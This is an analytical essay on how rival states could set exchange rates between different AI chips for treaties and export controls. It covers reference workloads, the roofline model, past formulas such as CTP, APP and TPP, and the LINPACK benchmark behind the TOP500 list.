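# Reference workloads as a basis for exchange rates between rival states' AI chips

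## What an exchange rate between AI chips is, and why the workload decides it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips, which differ widely in speed, memory and networking. Comparing two countries' computing power therefore requires adding up different kinds of chips. An exchange rate makes this possible by giving the number of one side's chips that count as equal to one of the other's.

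An exchange rate would already be useful in export policy. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) proposed that the United States hold its lead over China at a fixed ratio of total computing power, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, counting each chip according to its effectiveness. (The US export rule of January 2026, which lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as US customers do, needs no exchange rate because it compares H200s with H200s.) Phillips-Robins and Tan give no formula for effectiveness, but they note that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. One H200 is therefore worth either 1.32 or 1.5 of the Huawei chips, depending on which property counts. The difference between these rates is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of chips. The US government estimated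 that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Under a treaty with declared and inspected sites, both parties would know the number of chips much better, so the rate would matter more.

### The unit in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and gather most AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, no connected set of chips could exceed 16 "H100-equivalents", which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

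The unit takes its name from Nvidia's H100. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) in FP16, a 16-bit number format, or a Total Processing Performance (a rating used in US export rules) of about 15,800. Inspectors would rate a cluster by adding up the ratings of its chips. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, or one Huawei CloudMatrix 384 system would each exceed the limit.

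This unit measures peak performance, the most operations per second that a chip could do in theory at a stated number format. Delivered throughput, by contrast, is the useful work per second that a chip or system does on a real task, such as writing tokens (word fragments). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties, such as memory, affect AI training, but say operations per second matter more. That is a reasonable first approximation for an agreement aimed mainly at training.

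Their reason for choosing 16, however, depends on an assumption about delivered throughput. Sixteen H100s running in the 8-bit format FP8 at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring of a training run begins, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which the ban begins. The limit would treat 16 H100-equivalents of a chip without FP8 hardware the same way, even though they would take twice as long, or four times as long if their software also reached only a quarter of peak speed.

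Other conversions use other number formats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s by counting theoretical operations on 8-bit integers (INT8).

Traders in computing time face the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, describe two commercial units. For planned futures contracts, the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data use one H100 running in FP16 for one hour, and convert other chips with preset coefficients. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills its customers in units of 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 for one hour. Li and colleagues also rated several chips in a unit of their own, once from datasheets and once with empirical calibration. The two ratings differ by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31%, in the opposite direction, for Huawei's Ascend 910B, so the exchange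 rate between these two chips changes by a factor of about 2.5 with the method. That figure calls for some caution, because the researchers are promoting a unit based on calibration and concede that nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from datasheets.

Two parties that want to compare chips by delivered throughput instead of paper ratings need a reference workload, which is a task specified closely enough that both can run it on different hardware and compare the results. The exchange rate for one workload is the ratio of the chips' delivered throughputs on it. If one chip generates 600 tokens per second and another generates 1,000, the first is worth 0.6 of the second. A basket is a set of weighted reference workloads used to compute a single rate.

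### The roofline model

The ratio changes from one workload to the next because a chip has more than one speed limit. It does arithmetic, and it moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. These two activities overlap, so the slower one sets the pace. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple upper bound:

attainable speed = min(peak performance, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

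Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In the roofline model, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak performance, then stays flat. The intensity at which it levels off, called the ridge point, equals peak performance divided by memory bandwidth. A program below the ridge point is memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up, while a program above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from extra bandwidth.

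Take two invented chips. Chip A has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second (TB/s). Chip B has a peak of only 400 TFLOP/s but a bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s. Suppose a treaty allows one state 100,000 A chips and the other state an equal amount of computing power in B chips.

| Operations per byte | Speed of A (TFLOP/s) | Speed of B (TFLOP/s) | Worth of one B, in A chips | B chips allowed |
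|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 180 | 1.2 | about 83,000 |
| 200 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 150,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 250,000 |

At 50 operations per byte, memory limits both chips, and B is faster because it has more bandwidth. At 200, B has passed its ridge point of 111 and runs at its peak, while A, with a ridge point of 333, still speeds up as intensity rises. At 500, both run at their peaks. The chips are equal at about 133 operations per byte. Under this model, the rate for a fixed workload always lies between the ratio of the bandwidths (here 1.2) and the ratio of the peaks (here 0.4), so both sides can calculate from the datasheets in advance that the choice of workload can change the rate by up to a factor of three.

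Real chips show a similar spread. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists 989 TFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s for the H100, against 910 TFLOP/s and about 1.6 TB/s for Google's TPU v6e. One TPU v6e is therefore worth 0.92 of an H100 by peak compute and 0.48 by bandwidth. But the textbook reports that H100s usually achieve only 80–85% of their claimed peak, whereas TPUs come closer to 95%. With that correction, one TPU v6e is worth 1.03 to 1.09 H100s on compute-bound work. Google makes the TPU, so a rival might dispute those percentages.

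Williams and colleagues also measured the effect, on four computers of their day with two processors each. They tuned four scientific programs for every machine. Intel's Xeon had the highest peak performance of the four machines, and IBM's Cell still beat it on every program:

| | Xeon (GFLOP/s) | Cell (GFLOP/s) | Worth of one Cell machine, in Xeon machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 75 | 29 | 0.39 |
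| Sparse matrix-vector multiplication | 2.8 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Magnetic fluid simulation | 5.6 | 16.7 | 3.0 |
| Grid update (stencil) | 2.5 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| 3-D Fourier transform | 9.7 | 15.7 | 1.6 |

The Xeon needed at least 6.7 operations per byte to reach its peak, and none of these four programs performed more than 1.64. A committee that picked them as its basket would have rated one Cell as equal to several Xeons. If it had picked programs that perform many more operations per byte, it would probably have rated the Xeon above the Cell.

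### What a reference workload has to fix

A language model runs in two stages that lie on opposite sides of the ridge point. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and runs the model again for each token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training and often compute-bound, and decode as memory-bound. A workload with long prompts and short answers moves the rate between the invented chips towards 0.4, and one with short prompts and long answers moves it towards 1.2. The gap between compute and bandwidth can also widen over time. The paper reports that the 64-bit peak performance of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

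Training is not entirely compute-bound either. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, and this involves a language model generating many trial answers through decode.

**Batch size** is the number of requests or training examples that a system processes together. During decode, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory once per step, and every request in the batch shares that fetch, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. A larger batch therefore adds arithmetic without adding weight traffic. In the 16-bit format BF16, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity of this part of the work roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the batch size at which this work becomes compute-bound at about 240 for Google's TPU v5e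 and 298 for the H100.

The table for chips A and B therefore also describes decode with batches of 50, 200 and 500 very short requests. The model, number format and chips stay the same, but as the batch grows from 50 to 500 requests, the worth of a B chip falls from 1.2 A chips to 0.4.

**Sequence length**, the number of tokens that a model reads or writes in one request or training example, works in the other direction. For every earlier token in a request, the model keeps intermediate results in a store called the key-value cache, and it rereads the whole cache at each decode step. Requests cannot share their caches, so this traffic grows with the batch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible decode step for a single request as

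(bytes of weights + bytes of key-value cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate the sizes. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights in a 16-bit format. Its cache takes 1.3 GB for a request of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. With these figures, the worth of one B chip in A chips during decode comes to:

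| Requests in the batch | Very short requests | 4,000 tokens each | 128,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1.18 |

The calculation assumes that the chips reach their limits, read the caches after the work on the weights, have room for all the data and lose no time on the network. These assumptions are generous, especially in the bottom right corner, where the caches alone would fill about 21 terabytes. Even so, it is clear that large batches favour the chip with more arithmetic capacity, but long requests cancel most of that advantage.

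**A latency limit** is the longest wait a test allows, either for the first token or between tokens. It matters because operators choose the batch size and raise it as far as users will tolerate the wait. Google Cloud's customer guide *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends adding simultaneous requests until the system breaks the limit, then recording the tokens per second per chip.

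Suppose a group of eight A chips and a group of eight B chips each serve the same Llama model with requests of 4,000 tokens. If the limit is 40 milliseconds between tokens, the A group can handle about 545 requests at once and the B group about 443, so one B is worth 0.81 of an A. If the limit is 10 milliseconds, the A group spends 5.8 milliseconds fetching the weights and has time left for the caches of only 74 requests, while the B group can handle 110. One B is now worth about 1.5 A chips, which is outside the range from 0.4 to 1.2, because the two groups no longer run the same batch. At 5 milliseconds, the A group cannot serve any requests, so the rate has no finite value.

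**The choice of model** also affects the exchange rate. GPT-3, an older design, needs 19.3 GB of cache for the request that needs only 1.3 GB in Llama 3, by Patel and Singh's figures, because several parts of Llama 3's attention mechanism share the same stored data. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. A large batch still uses nearly all the experts, so the chip fetches almost all the weights but does little more than a quarter of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. With 200 short requests, the intensity drops from about 200 operations per byte to about 55, and a B chip is worth 1.2 A chips instead of 0.67.

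Even the shape of a model's matrices can favour one manufacturer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B splits its attention mechanism into blocks 64 numbers wide. The matrix units of Google's recent TPUs work on grids of 256 by 256, so the chip pads the empty space with zeros. Google Cloud warns that a test with this model would understate the TPU's performance, and advises measuring an accelerator's peak performance with models designed for its geometry, such as Google's own Gemma 4. This advice is technically sound, but if each side of a treaty tested with a model designed for its own chips, they would no longer have a common workload.

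**Precision** means the number format used in the arithmetic, such as BF16, FP8, FP4 or INT8. Fewer bits mean fewer bytes to fetch and, on chips with the right circuits, more operations per second. If both gains are equal, the batch size at which the chip becomes compute-bound hardly changes. How To Scale Your Model calculates 243 for the TPU v5e in INT8, against 240 in BF16. The exchange rate changes when only one side's chip has the circuits. If chip A has an FP8 mode at 2,000 TFLOP/s and B has none, B's worth on compute-bound work falls from 0.4 to 0.2. On memory-bound decode it can stay at 1.2, because B can still store its weights in 8 bits and convert them before use. Lower precision can also worsen a model's answers, so a specification has to state how much accuracy a party may give up for speed.

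**Parallelism settings** determine how a model and its data are split across many chips, which makes the network another limit on speed. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two TPUs each multiply half of a matrix and then exchange partial sums. Each chip can do 197 TFLOP/s and send 45 GB per second in each direction. Whatever the batch size, the network is the limit unless the dimension along which the matrix is split exceeds 8,755. Ma and Patterson point out that the messages between chips during decode are small and frequent, so the delay per message matters more than the network's bandwidth. An exchange rate measured on eight chips may therefore not hold for 4,096, and a treaty about large clusters would have to state the cluster size too.

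### The incentive to look slow

Chip vendors in benchmark contests want their products to look fast, and so do sellers of computing time. Li and colleagues therefore design their system with spot checks frequent enough that a seller who claims too much can expect to lose money.

A state under a cap wants its own chips to look slow. Its allowance equals the cap divided by the worth of one of its chips, so a lower rating allows it more chips. At 200 operations per byte, chip B delivers 400 TFLOP/s and its owner may hold 150,000. If the owner shows inspectors a result of 300 TFLOP/s, the worth of a B falls to 0.5 and the allowance rises to 200,000 chips, which in real use equal about 133,000 A chips. The owner of the A chips also gains from understating their speed, because a poor result for A makes each B look more valuable and shrinks the rival's allowance.

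A state could under-report in this way without tampering with the hardware. Williams and colleagues calculated that, without standard improvements to the code, the ceiling of one AMD processor system would fall from 17.6 to 2.2 GFLOP/s on arithmetic and from 15 to 2.7 GB per second on memory traffic. Google Cloud treats a model result below the chip's roofline as a sign that the software needs more work. That is usually the right diagnosis, but it would also be the natural excuse for a state that had held back its best software. An honest result can also become outdated if engineers improve the software after the signing.

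A state could pursue the same end openly when negotiating the workload. The owner of the B chips would argue for training, long prompts and large batches of short requests. The owner of the A chips would argue for long conversations under a tight latency limit. Each could defend its proposal in good faith, since people use AI chips for all of these.

Whether a Chinese chipmaker would gain from a high or a low rating depends on the rule. Phillips-Robins and Tan would let the United States export chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, so a high rating would help the chipmaker. They exclude one-off prototypes to keep Chinese companies from gaming the comparison by making their chips look better than they are. Under their limit on total quantity, a low rating would help, because the smaller China's computing power appears, the more chips it could import before the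 ratio reached its target.

An owner who holds back a chip's performance in a test is harder to catch than one who exaggerates it. A test run proves only that the chip can go at least as fast as it did, unless the rival's engineers are allowed to tune it themselves. Peak performance and memory bandwidth set an upper limit on its speed that does not depend on how hard the owner tries. Paper ratings therefore have an advantage under a cap that they lack in a sales contest, even though they don't account for the workload.

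## Export control formulas that rate chips without running anything

Governments have long used paper ratings to decide which computers their companies may sell abroad. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep goods with military uses out of the Eastern Bloc. A shared limit on computers works only if officials in every member country give the same machine the same rating. Exporters prefer low ratings because machines below the limit are easier to sell abroad. A state under a cap has a similar incentive.

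### The test programs proposed in 1988

In the 1980s US officials rated scientific computers by a theoretical "floating point data rate", which became harder to calculate as designs changed. The Commerce Department's export office asked six experts, most of them from NASA and the national laboratories, whether test programs could replace it. *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) recommended four tests. One, related to the LINPACK benchmark, solved a system of 1,000 linear equations. The others measured arithmetic on vectors (rows of numbers), arithmetic on single numbers, and logical operations on bits.

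The panel assumed that a foreign buyer would choose a computer well suited to its purpose, so it scored each machine near its best performance. Manufacturers could rewrite the linear-equations program in any way that still gave correct answers. On the five programs for single numbers, only the best three results would count. For every test except the linear equations, evaluators would multiply one processor's result by the number of processors, as if the processors never had to wait for one another. Two of the panel's six members were uncomfortable with that multiplication.

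Bailey and colleagues wanted a separate export limit for each test. A combined score would need weights, and they argued weights make sense only when the evaluator knows the buyer's programs in detail. Rivals trying to agree on a basket of AI workloads would face the same problem, since neither knows exactly what the other runs.

Independent laboratories could do the testing, and the panel expected that publishing the results widely would encourage manufacturers to be accurate. That might have worked with companies that had customers to impress, but it would do much less to restrain a state that makes chips for its own use.

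### Composite Theoretical Performance

The Commerce Department adopted another formula instead, called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), and used it from August 1991 to April 2006. The unit was one million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor, the core of the formula was

theoretical performance = operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

where word length is the number of bits in each number. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 16-bit numbers counted as half. A processor capable of 500 million 64-bit operations per second therefore scored 500 MTOPS, and so did one capable of 1,000 million 16-bit operations. Intel's 386, a personal computer chip of the 1980s, came to about 6 MTOPS.

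Gordon Bell, in *If you like pointless exercises*, an opinion column of May 1991, objected that no machine could ever reach its CTP rating, because the formula mixed several kinds of operation with data rates and arbitrary constants. The older metric had at least come close to manufacturers' advertised speeds and could be checked by experiment. Bell was chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, so he had a commercial interest in the matter. He wanted the government to set its limits using LINPACK or other well-known tests, chosen according to the use it feared, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking.

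It is not entirely clear why officials preferred CTP to test programs, but a later handbook from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives the likely reasons. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) requires a rating system to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and capable of producing a single number, and it traces these requirements to the CTP handbook of 1991. The panel's four tests produced four numbers, all of which depended on software. According to the guide, compilers and tuning can in some cases double an application's speed, so two honest testers could give the same machine ratings that differ by a factor of two.

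A formula can also rate a machine that nobody has built yet. In 2005 governments set an export limit for computer software and technology by rating chips that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007.

CTP nevertheless became less accurate as processors changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had acquired multimedia circuits for fast work on short numbers. CTP counted this work, which overstated the machines' scientific capability by up to a factor of two and rated systems built from ordinary processors on a level with specialised supercomputers. Ratings calculated on paper can also cause disputes. Calculating CTP sometimes required proprietary design details, and even then, according to the guide, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value.

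The limits also went out of date quickly. The US national security threshold was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and had risen to 6,500 by October 2001 (Export Administration Regulations, *Commerce Control List*, 2001). In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) had already recommended a review at least once a year. They also warned that CTP ignored communication between computers, which some military applications depend on.

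From 1999 onwards, people suggested replacements for CTP that ranged from counting processors to including memory or network bandwidth. The bureau found that each either raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data than CTP did.

### Adjusted Peak Performance and the vector factor

The successor to CoCom is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It had 40 members in 2006, and China was not one of them. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new formula, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

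APP = 0.9 × peak of the vector processors + 0.3 × peak of all other processors

The peaks are measured in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, and the result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. A single processor in the SX-8, a vector supercomputer made by the Japanese company NEC, runs at 2 GHz and completes eight operations per cycle, so its peak is 0.016 TFLOP/s and its rating is 0.0144 WT.

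The adjustment factor reflects the share of peak performance that machines typically reached in practice. Vector machines came closest to their peaks on the widest range of applications. US officials chose the factor's two values after studying applications and LINPACK results, and the bureau calls 0.3 "a rough approximation". Measured benchmarks entered the formula only once, as a constant for a whole class of machines, so an exporter could not change the factor by running a test badly.

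The factor helped makers of non-vector machines, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and hurt makers of vector machines. The export limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 TFLOP/s and any other machine at 2.5 TFLOP/s. NEC could put 52 processors into an SX-8 before crossing the limit, while the US company Cray could put 480 into its XT3, which used ordinary AMD Opteron processors. Cray also sold a vector machine, the X1E, so the factor both helped and hurt it. Japan had jointly proposed the formula even though it burdened NEC.

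The worked examples in the guide make it possible to compare machines with 1,024 processors each:

| Machine | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Rating (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E (vector) | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector) | 16.4 | 14.7 |
| Cray XT3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| IBM BlueGene/L | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| Opteron servers linked by Ethernet | 5.3 | 0.006 |

The last row follows from a separate rule. If a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand connects the servers, exporters rate only the fastest server. The Opterons in the XT3 have the same peak speed as those in the Ethernet cluster, but because Cray's network is proprietary, they count 256 times as much, which is more than any plausible difference in useful speed would justify.

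Discounting clusters built from standard parts makes sense for export control, which aimed to identify machines that governments could still keep from other countries. Anyone could assemble such a cluster, and Chinese ones already appeared on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. An exchange rate would have to count everything a country has, including hardware that nobody can control.

The definition of a vector processor is another weak point. It requires at least two vector units and eight registers that hold at least 64 numbers each, so a processor whose registers held only 32 numbers would get the factor 0.3 however efficiently it worked. Factors for classes of AI chips would need similar definitions, and each side could design its next chip to fall just outside the less favourable class.

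### Total Processing Performance

APP gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers, so it is of little use for AI chips, which do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer. For these chips the United States has since 2022 used a different measure, which it named Total Processing Performance (TPP) in 2023:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

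TPP, which has no named unit, is a chip's speed in a given number format multiplied by the format's length in bits. Regulators use the highest value among the formats the chip supports. The H100's rating of about 15,800 in the draft treaty is its FP16 speed multiplied by 16 bits (990 × 16). FP8 gives the same rating because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

The three formulas weight short numbers very differently. The table gives the weight of one floating-point operation relative to a 64-bit operation.

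| Bits per number | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

A rating calculated on paper therefore still contains a judgement about which work matters. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, estimates, without running any programs, how much new AI computing power the United States and China would each gain in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. The estimated US gain is 21 times China's if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated in FP8, and 49 times if they are rated in FP4.

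TPP falls between these two approaches. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, performs three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8. TPP counts each FP4 operation half as much, so the FP4 mode raises the chip's rating by 50%. IFP mostly uses FP8 to compare chips because leading laboratories were not yet known to train large models in FP4.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2026 the US government eased its restrictions on selling some advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The bandwidth limit covers a property that TPP does not measure. The bureau did not combine the two properties into one number, just as the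 1988 panel had kept its tests separate.

The rule also caps sales to China at half of US sales, but it describes the unit in two ways. The introduction uses the phrase "aggregate shipments of the product", which suggests a count of chips. The binding paragraph limits the aggregate TPP exported to China or Macau to 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers "for the same advanced computing commodities". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also states the share in TPP.

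For a single product the two readings give the same answer, because every H200 has the same TPP, which cancels out. They would differ if the government pooled several products. A chip with a TPP just below the limit of 21,000 would then count as 1.33 H200s, so selling two such chips in the United States would allow 1.33 H200s to go to China. The words "for the same advanced computing commodities" appear to rule out pooling.

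The total covers US shipments of a chip from the first one to the date of the licence application, including chips since retired by their US owners. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, which would allow 850,000 to go to China. Including the MI325X would raise the allowance to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. Analysts need a conversion rate to add the two chips together, although the rule itself doesn't require one.

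Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are "at or below" the declared values. It may test a sample from each batch. Checking for an upper limit makes sense because the exporter gains if a chip appears slower than it is. To rule out a hidden faster mode, the laboratory would also have to examine the chip's design or the settings that limit its speed.

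### What a peak rating prevents and what it leaves out

The best argument for a formula is that nobody can lower the result by running a chip badly. Inspectors calculate the rating from the number of arithmetic units, the operations each performs per cycle and the clock speed. Both sides can calculate the exchange rate before they sign an agreement, without showing each other their software. The guide calls the APP rating a "not to exceed" value, and an upper bound is a cautious choice for a treaty that caps computing power.

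The APP rules also make it difficult to understate a chip's specification. If a processor has several modes, the exporter must use the fastest one. If a manual or brochure claims that a computer can perform operations simultaneously, the exporter must assume that it can, so companies can't easily advertise one speed to customers and declare a lower one to officials. A government that builds chips only for itself doesn't publish brochures, so its rivals would need access to the chips or their designs to check their speed.

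APP has gaps even with full access. When a manufacturer sells a computer with some of its speed locked and charges extra to unlock it, APP counts only the speed available at shipment. Under a cap, a state could declare chips in a slow configuration and unlock them later, unless the treaty rated the hardware at its full unlocked speed. Reconfigurable chips, whose users decide what the circuits do, have no fixed peak. For the SRC-7, a machine that uses such chips, the guide relies on a figure found by experiment.

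Memory is the most serious omission for AI. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, but the H200 runs finished models better because it has more and faster memory. The two chips have the same TPP. In the earlier example of chips A and B, a peak rating would allow B's owner 250,000 chips, although about 83,000 would match the other side on memory-bound decode.

A peak rating therefore gives chipmakers a reason to combine modest arithmetic speed with fast memory. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with the US thresholds. IFP estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, yet Phillips-Robins and Tan describe the H20 as a chip focused on inference, the running of finished models, which depends heavily on memory. A state under a treaty cap would have the same reason to design such chips.

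TPP also omits the network that connects chips in a cluster, so two clusters with equal total TPP can differ greatly in how well they train a large model. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth but sets no limit on it.

Negotiators could disagree most sharply about software. By peak performance, 100,000 H200s equal about 132,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. IFP argues that the real gap is wider because Huawei's software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. If a 910C delivered only half as much useful work as an H200, a rate based on delivered throughput would allow 200,000 910Cs for 100,000 H200s. Chinese negotiators would then have good reason to ask for measured tests, while American negotiators could reply that the software will improve after the treaty has fixed the number of chips.

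## LINPACK and the TOP500 list, one workload for every machine

LINPACK is a test in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations. The organisers of the TOP500 list have used it since 1993 to rank the world's fastest supercomputers, and American, Chinese and Japanese laboratories have competed for first place. LINPACK is a rare case of rival states accepting a single measured workload for decades.

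Before the TOP500 list existed, *The Current State of the Art in Evaluation of Supercomputers*, a chapter of a 1986 US National Academies report, concluded that no measure of supercomputer performance had universal acceptance. People quoted millions of floating-point operations per second (MFLOP/s), but the figure could be the hardware's peak speed or its speed on a short loop or a whole program.

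### How the test works

The test uses a system of equations written as Ax = b. A is a square table of n × n known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers, and x contains the n unknowns. The table is dense, which means that almost none of its entries are zero. A run has four steps:

1. A standard program fills A and b with numbers.
2. The computer splits A into a lower triangular table L and an upper triangular table U. It does this by subtracting multiples of one row from the rows below it, one column at a time. Before each subtraction it swaps rows so that it divides by the largest available entry, which keeps rounding errors small. The procedure is called LU factorization with partial pivoting.
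3. The computer finds x by substitution, first through L and then through U.
4. It puts x back into the original equations and calculates the residual, ‖Ax − b‖ ÷ (‖A‖ ‖x‖), which measures the remaining error. If the answer is right, the residual is about as small as the rounding error of 64-bit numbers.

At step k of the factorization, the computer updates (n − k)² entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction each. Over all n steps this adds up to about 2n³/3 operations, and the substitutions add 2n². The score is therefore

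speed = (2/3 n³ + 2n²) ÷ running time

In the TOP500 list, Rmax is the best speed a machine achieves, Nmax is the problem size at which it reaches that speed, and Rpeak is its theoretical peak performance.

For LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) give an Nmax of 37,647,359 and an Rmax of 2,198 PFLOP/s (one PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). The formula then gives 3.6 × 10^22 operations and a running time of about 4.5 hours. At eight bytes per entry, the table A takes up 11.3 petabytes. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists only about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory, plus 11.5 petabytes of slower memory. Most of the table must have been in the slower memory, yet LineShine still reached 80% of its peak, because the number of operations grows with n³ and the amount of data only with n², which gives a large problem a very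 high arithmetic intensity. LINPACK scores therefore depend mainly on arithmetic speed, and slow memory hardly lowers them.

### What the rules fix and what they leave free

Jack Dongarra, the US computer scientist who introduced the benchmark, originally collected results for small problems. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, described one test with n = 100, in which nobody could change the code, not even the comments. In another, with n = 1,000, manufacturers could rewrite the solver as they liked. His tables include single processors from Cray and NEC:

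| | Cray Y-MP C90 (MFLOP/s) | NEC SX-3/14R (MFLOP/s) | Worth of one NEC, in Crays |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100, fixed code | 387 | 368 | 0.95 |
| n = 1,000, free code | 874 | 5,199 | 5.9 |
| Peak performance | 952 | 6,400 | 6.7 |

Both tests solve linear equations, but the size of the problem and the freedom to tune the code change the exchange rate by a factor of six. Dongarra explained that fast machines may not reach full speed on small problems. Even n = 1,000 was too small for computers with many processors, so he added a third test in which each site chose its own n. The TOP500 list uses this version. The designers of MLPerf, a later benchmark for AI systems, followed the third test's example when they left the batch size free.

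TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* gives the current rules, which fix the method, the operation count and the use of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Sites may not use Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because they would get credit for work their machines had not done. They also may not solve the system in lower precision and then refine the answer, or imitate 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with integer operations. Sites may choose almost everything else, including the problem size, the code and how they divide the work among processors.

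This freedom produces comparable results because every site wants a high score, so it looks for the best problem size and code. A state under a cap could use the same freedom to make its machines look slow. In Dongarra's 1993 tables, a 16-processor Cray C90 reached 64% of its peak with tuned code at n = 1,000 and 3% with the fixed code at n = 100.

Such a drop should show up in the TOP500 data's figure for N1/2, the problem size at which a machine runs at half of Rmax. LineShine's entry is 29,880,729, which is exactly its Nmax divided by the cube root of two, rounded to a whole number. A problem of that size needs half as many operations as one of size Nmax, but the machine wouldn't necessarily run it at half the speed. Somebody almost certainly calculated the entry instead of measuring it. The ranking doesn't depend on this number, but treaty inspectors would need a real measurement.

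### Why rival states accepted it

The TOP500 organisers chose LINPACK because it was widely used and results existed for almost all relevant systems. It was also cheap to run, since sites can download the software and a run takes hours. At 42 megawatts, LineShine's run would have used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. The same problem works on machines of very different sizes, and Dongarra's 1993 report already covered everything from home computers to the largest Crays.

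Checking the answer takes little work, because calculating Ax requires about 2n² operations, which for LineShine's problem is 12.5 million times fewer than solving the system. The residual proves that someone solved the equations, but not how long the run took or which processors did the work. Dongarra asked users to send in the output of their runs and admitted that errors were bound to remain in his tables. An organiser may visit important machines, and Dongarra recently inspected LineShine, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*.

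No manufacturer owns the LINPACK problem and each site can write its own solver, so no competitor has to run a rival's code. A site can also take part without revealing much about its hardware. According to Dongarra's report on LineShine, the Chinese centre did not state who made the processor or how it was made.

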